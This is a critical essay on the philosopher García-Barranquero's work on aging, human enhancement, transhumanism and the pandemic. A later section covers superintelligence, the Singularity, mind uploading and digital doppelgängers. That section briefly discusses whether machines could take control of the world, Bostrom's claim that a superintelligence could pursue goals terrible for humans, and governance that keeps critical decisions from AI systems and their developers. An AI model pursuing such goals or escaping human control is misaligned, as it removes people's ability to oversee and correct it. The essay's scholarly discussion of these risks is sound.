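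García-Barranquero said something close to Levin's view in 2021, when he asked how he could accept a life he could hardly imagine. He can fairly reply that he was talking about uploads and had already separated digital immortality from indefinite life, and that a healthy body is much easier to imagine. But he also argued then that whether more life is better depends on the person and the moment. In a footnote he credits to de Grey, he says it is incoherent to have an opinion about the attractiveness of living to 1,000, or only to 100. By that standard, he could say that he would like an ageless body now, but he and Llorca Albareda make the much more general claim that an ageless body would be better.

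### Enhancement without transhumanism

The reply to Levin assumes that we can improve the body without being transhumanists. García-Barranquero and Marcos Alonso Fernández, of the Complutense University of Madrid, defend this view in *Differentiating Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* (2025). Human enhancement means using technology to improve human capacities beyond treating disease. Transhumanists want this too, so García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández look for differences in what transhumanists and other supporters of enhancement mean by the term, and in how much they value the biological body.

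On this account, supporters of human enhancement want to help people live better by improving particular capacities they already have. A supporter can accept one enhancement and reject another. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, for example, want to use biotechnology to improve our moral capacities because they think more knowledge without better morals would make us more dangerous. John Harris, who also supports enhancement, objects that this would take away our freedom to do wrong.

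Transhumanists, by contrast, want every enhancement at the highest possible level, as steps towards a new species. They would generally prefer 1,000 years of life to 200. A supporter of enhancement might prefer 200, because that would be enough time to finish many projects people now leave unfinished but would not make life very different. García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández add that even an attractive enhancement can become a punishment. A person with a perfect memory might be unable to stop reliving a heartbreak.

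They draw a similar contrast over the body. Supporters of enhancement accept that the body limits us but think we need it to experience the world as human beings do, so they want to reduce the damage it suffers. Transhumanists see it mainly as a source of suffering that we should eventually leave behind. García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández therefore class indefinite life as enhancement and digital immortality as transhumanism. They use de Grey's work on rejuvenation to illustrate enhancement, whereas Levin counts de Grey as a transhumanist.

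García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández distinguish transhumanists from supporters of enhancement by their aims. A transhumanist may be content with small, slow changes if they eventually lead beyond the species, and a supporter of enhancement may accept a drastic improvement in one capacity. They say this division differs from Agar's earlier one between moderate enhancement, which stays within or close to current human potential, and radical enhancement, which goes far beyond it. Porter's *Bioethics and Transhumanism* (2017) also defines transhumanism by its ultimate goal of becoming posthuman.

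So the division fits patient transhumanists but not selective ones. Bostrom defines a posthuman as a human being with at least one posthuman capacity, and healthspan, the time a person stays healthy, is one of the three general capacities he considers. By his definition, someone who wants only to stay healthy for centuries in a biological body wants to be posthuman, but García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández would probably say that this person supports enhancement. García-Barranquero's own position is very close to this person's, so his claim that an ageless body need not be posthuman depends on rejecting Bostrom's definition. Levin also mentions two writers sympathetic to transhumanism, Alcibiades Malapi-Nelson and Steve Fuller, who do not share its enthusiasm for agelessness and so do not want every enhancement.

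García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández hope their distinction will help society decide which technologies to support. They concede that enhancements might accumulate until the two positions converge, and say that only time will tell. I doubt that a division based on aims can guide society's decision, since a transhumanist and a cautious doctor may want the same treatment for different reasons.

### Capabilities as a goal of medicine

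In *Doctor, please make me freer* (2021), Jon Rueda, García-Barranquero and Lara consider whether doctors should provide enhancements. Naturalists, as the paper uses the term, think medicine should only prevent and treat disease. Welfarists would also allow enhancements that increase people's subjective well-being. Rueda and colleagues reject both views. They propose that medicine may provide treatments and enhancements if these improve the capabilities that make people free to pursue their own idea of well-being.

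Naturalism does not fit everything that doctors already do. *Well-being and enhancement*, a reassessment of the welfarist account, cites reproductive medicine as work that goes beyond healing, and questions whether medicine has any clear goals that exclude enhancement. Welfarism is harder to dismiss. Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane define enhancement as a change that raises a person's chances of leading a good life, which need not feel good. García-Barranquero adopted their idea of living better in his article on immortality, published the same year.

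The capabilities proposal could have made his work on aging easier. If medicine may also expand what people can do, doctors could treat aging without anyone first having to show that it is a disease.

But the proposal lacks a criterion for where enhancement should stop. Almost any new power gives people more freedom to pursue their own well-being, and transhumanists defend their programme on the same grounds. In 2025, García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández said that supporters of enhancement would never seek endless possibilities for as many life projects as we can imagine, but they need a reason other than freedom for this limit.

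### The pandemic and human vulnerability

García-Barranquero and Diéguez say that transhumanists and their critics agreed that COVID-19 had revealed how easily something outside our control can harm or kill us. Zoltan Istvan, whom they describe as the leader of the US Transhumanist Party, wrote on Twitter that the coronavirus was helping the world understand why belief in transhumanism was necessary. García-Barranquero and Diéguez develop the argument on the transhumanists' behalf, saying that stronger bodies would have resisted the virus, emotional enhancement would have made lockdown easier to bear, and better moral capacities might have made people more considerate towards each other.

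Critics drew the opposite lesson. They pointed out that while some people dreamed of colonizing Mars, a virus was infecting people on Earth, and the first defences against it were lockdowns and social distancing, which needed little technology. They also saw value in shared vulnerability, as when nurses worked shifts of more than 24 hours and people recognized their own fear in others. The "double effect" of the title is that the pandemic strengthened both sides' existing beliefs.

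García-Barranquero and Diéguez side mostly with the critics. They hope to reduce vulnerability rather than eliminate it, through stronger public health systems and more research on the diseases that kill most people, especially in poor countries. Only uploading could eliminate vulnerability, and they consider it unfeasible for now and less desirable than its supporters say. They also claim that transhumanism lost credibility during the pandemic, citing other critics but no surveys. This claim is hard to reconcile with a double effect that was supposed to strengthen both sides.

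They call vulnerability a valuable part of being human, yet a year later García-Barranquero argued that biological aging, which makes us increasingly vulnerable, has no value. The two views are compatible, because people who did not age could still catch a virus and would still need one another. But he has not explained why being vulnerable to infection and accident is valuable if growing frail is not.

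## Artificial intelligence, the Singularity and digital life

García-Barranquero has written much less about artificial intelligence than about aging, although PhilPeople lists the Singularity and mind uploading among his areas of specialization. He discusses AI most fully in a 2023 chapter written with Diéguez. It appears at the end of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Lara and Deckers, in a part called "The Need for AI Boundaries".

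### Doubts about superintelligence

In *The Singularity, Superintelligent Machines, and Mind Uploading*, Diéguez and García-Barranquero (2023) ask whether we will ever have an "artificial general superintelligence" and what it would do to our species. Such a machine would far exceed us at nearly every intellectual task, unlike programs that do only one kind of job, such as playing chess or deciding who gets a loan. Diéguez and García-Barranquero compare several definitions of general superintelligence and consider how it might change daily life, whether it would cooperate or conflict with people, and whether it might be more creative and even wiser than we are.

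Including wisdom in the definition of superintelligence assumes away much of the danger, because we would expect a wise machine to have good aims. Bostrom, whose account of superintelligence they also discuss, has argued that an extremely intelligent machine could pursue almost any goal. On that view, a superintelligence could have goals that are terrible for us and be very good at achieving them.

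They then discuss Kurzweil's forecasts. Kurzweil extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, into a "law of accelerating returns", under which technology as a whole advances exponentially because each advance provides better tools for making the next. Diéguez and García-Barranquero do not find it plausible that the technical development of AI will lead to superintelligent machines, or that machines will take control of the world, at least deliberately and consciously.

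In *Review of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Intropi (2026) concludes from the chapter that we need a sound empirical discussion of whether we could ever reach the Singularity, which would help reduce the futuristic hype. Intropi agrees that a superintelligence would be a danger to humanity worth worrying about, but gives priority to how AI affects our lives now and in the foreseeable future.

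García-Barranquero had compared human lifespans to sprinting records, which athletes can keep breaking without ever running like the Flash. The comparison gives a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend a curve. It supports doubts about Kurzweil's dates better than it supports the stronger claim that superintelligence is implausible, because we know a lot about what human bones and muscles can do, but nobody knows of a similar limit for machines.

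The chapter's scepticism also dates from 2023, when it was still reasonable to say that only specialized AI existed. By late 2026 the leading models were solving famous open problems in mathematics and doing a growing share of AI research. These advances make the chapter's advice about control more urgent and the idea of superintelligence much harder to dismiss, though they do not prove that it is coming.

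### Who should make the decisions

Diéguez and García-Barranquero conclude that our future will depend largely on how well we manage the development of AI. They want governance that prevents both automated systems and their creators from making critical decisions. They see such governance as a way to avoid the worst outcomes of superintelligence and ensure that AI benefits humanity.

This advice is consistent with Diéguez and García-Barranquero's doubt that machines will seize power on purpose, because people could still give up control out of convenience, even to machines that are not superintelligent and have no desires. For example, a hospital that always follows its diagnostic software has handed over its decisions, and its doctors may eventually lose the skill to check them.

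Their distrust of developers matters because people often ask for a human to have the final say over an AI system, which gives the public little protection if that person works for the company that sells it. Another chapter in the book supports their view. According to Intropi's summary, companies that regulate themselves may address only some of the risks to society, and full compliance requires a public authority with the power to enforce it.

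Diéguez had long been interested in the question of control. Diéguez (2001) described what leading AI researchers expected intelligent machines to do to society, and criticized their views by asking whether people can control the development of technology at all. García-Barranquero shares responsibility for the 2023 conclusions, but he came to the subject through immortality, which takes up the rest of the chapter. There the two authors call mind uploading a very remote possibility and repeat the doubt that a copy of someone's mind would be that person.

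García-Barranquero has also belonged to two funded projects on related subjects, one on AI and human autonomy (grant PID2022-137953OB-I00) and one on citizen-based governance of AI (grant TED2021-129402B-C22). The second seems like a natural response to the worry about leaving decisions to developers. Researchers join projects for many reasons, though, so we can't infer from his membership what powers he would give to citizens or which rules he would support. The chapter with Diéguez is much better evidence of his views.

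### Is the Singularity inevitable?

In his 2020 thesis, García-Barranquero wrote that he completely agreed with João Pedro de Magalhães, a biologist of aging, "who advocates that the Singularity will be inevitable". Read on its own, this is a confident prediction, and it seems to contradict the chapter he wrote with Diéguez three years later, in which they doubted that superintelligent machines would ever exist.

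García-Barranquero probably used "inevitable" to mean that we could not escape the Singularity once it came. He used the word right after remarking that the Singularity would affect everyone, in a passage on what he calls the "obligatory nature of immortality" in transhumanism. His concern there is that nobody could opt out.

The rest of the thesis chapter also makes it unlikely that he was firmly predicting the Singularity. He calls immortality a hypothetical scenario with an "absolute lack of scientific-technological evidence" and uploading quite improbable. He could doubt uploading and still be sure of the Singularity, but he gives no argument for such certainty, which would be a strange omission given how wary he is of technological promises in the thesis.

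Even if García-Barranquero was predicting the Singularity, that would not make him a transhumanist, because transhumanists also want it to happen. In a footnote he points out that predicting a future is different from wanting it, and that for many people the future that may come is far from the one they would choose. He also quotes de Magalhães's question whether the Singularity will be "a bridge to wonderland" or the end of human civilization, so de Magalhães was not simply welcoming it either.

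The thesis and the 2023 chapter also define the Singularity differently. The thesis defines it as the moment of unpredictable change that Kurzweil expects, after which there is no distinction between human and machine. The chapter defines it as the emergence of superintelligent machines that will take control of the world. A person could consistently expect the first and doubt the second, because biotechnology and computing might together transform human life beyond recognition while people, or some people, stayed in charge.

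However, the broader definition makes it easier to claim that the Singularity is inevitable. Nobody in 1900 could have foreseen much of life in 2000, yet we do not usually say that a Singularity occurred in between. The claim is close to a truism if a Singularity requires only unpredictable change. If the change must also erase the difference between human beings and machines, it is far from obvious that it will happen, and García-Barranquero would need the kind of evidence he finds missing from Kurzweil's work to support his claim.

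### Growing old without aging

García-Barranquero's later work on digital technology has focused less on the distant future. In "Old by obsolescence" (2024), he and Llorca Albareda consider social aging, which depends on how a society values people as they get older. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they think scientists and philosophers who study aging have concentrated on the body and the passage of time, although our concept of aging depends "decisively" on these social judgements.

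They identify what they call the paradox of aging in the digital era. Digital technology can make people obsolete, and so socially old, while they are still young and healthy. For example, a firm might replace the software that a 40-year-old accountant has used for her whole career. Her health would be unchanged, but her colleagues might begin to treat her as if her best years were over.

An anti-aging treatment would not help her and might prolong the problem. A person who took the Peter Pan drug from 20 to 80 would stay physically young but would have to keep up with sixty years of new technology. García-Barranquero's usual goal of a longer healthy life is therefore incomplete unless people can also remain useful or society stops valuing them mainly for their usefulness.

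The idea also complicates his earlier claim, made with Llorca Albareda and Díaz-Cobacho, that the benefits of growing older come from the passage of time. Obsolescence is a harm that comes with time and does not involve the body. They could reasonably reply that society causes this harm, not time itself, but many of the benefits they attributed to time, such as long friendships, also depend on other people.

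It is unclear whether obsolescence should count as aging. In his thesis, García-Barranquero reserved the word for degeneration, and the accountant might say that she is only out of practice. She could take a course, or her firm could buy a program that is easier to use, whereas nobody can yet repair damaged cells so easily. The strongest reason to call her socially old is that other people would treat her as they treat the old, but that treatment reflects prejudice, which may be a reason to reject the label.

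AI could make the problem worse, though perhaps in a different way. Llorca Albareda also co-wrote the chapter on virtual assistants in Lara and Deckers's book, which considers whether depending on them could erode our abilities until human skills hardly matter. If everyone lost their skills at once, nobody would be obsolete compared with their neighbours. Social aging seems to require that others have kept up, so it is more likely while AI helps some workers much more than others.

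### Digital doppelgängers

A 2025 commentary in the *American Journal of Bioethics* returns to life extension through digital doppelgängers, which are AI systems trained on data about a particular person to imitate them. In his thesis, García-Barranquero had written that an upload might look like "an avatar behaving, thinking, and reacting like a person", built from that person's digital archive. A doppelgänger is a modest version of this, since making one doesn't require a brain scan and the original person can go on living alongside it.

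The commentary is a response to Samuel Iglesias and colleagues, who argued that doppelgängers could offer a kind of life extension. They suggest that even if the copy is not the same person as the original, it could still provide some of what people want from a longer life, such as the completion of an unfinished project.

This is a difficult argument for García-Barranquero to answer with his doubts about uploading, because Iglesias and colleagues can accept that the copy is neither conscious nor the same person. He needed a new objection, and the title of the commentary, "Who Achieves What?", indicates where he found it. (He may have had co-authors, whom PhilPeople does not list.)

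The objection concerns what the subtitle calls the subjective dimension of objective goods. An objective good makes a person's life better whether or not they enjoy it, and achievement is a standard example. But an achievement also has to belong to somebody. If a doppelgänger finishes a writer's novel after her death, it does not follow that she has achieved anything more.

Iglesias and colleagues could reply that we already give people credit for work that others complete. Mozart died before finishing the Requiem, and Franz Xaver Süssmayr completed it, yet most of us still think of it as Mozart's. That seems right because Mozart had written so much of it. A doppelgänger that wrote a book's last chapter from the author's detailed notes might likewise extend the author's achievement a little. One that wrote new novels a century later would have a much weaker claim to do so, even if it imitated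 the author's style perfectly.

The objection is weaker against benefits to other people. A doppelgänger of a dead father might comfort his daughter or tell her children family stories, and they could benefit without believing that he was speaking. García-Barranquero could accept this and still deny that the doppelgänger extended the father's life. It would be more valuable to his daughter than a photograph, but for the same sort of reason.

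In his thesis, García-Barranquero reports transhumanists' suggestion that uploading could let people create several avatars of themselves to accomplish their goals. If the avatars are different people, they would accomplish those goals instead of the original person. Many of the things he wants more time for, such as watching the sunset at Oriental Bay in Wellington, cooking Asian food and playing the piano, are not accomplishments, and he would not experience them if a doppelgänger did them instead.
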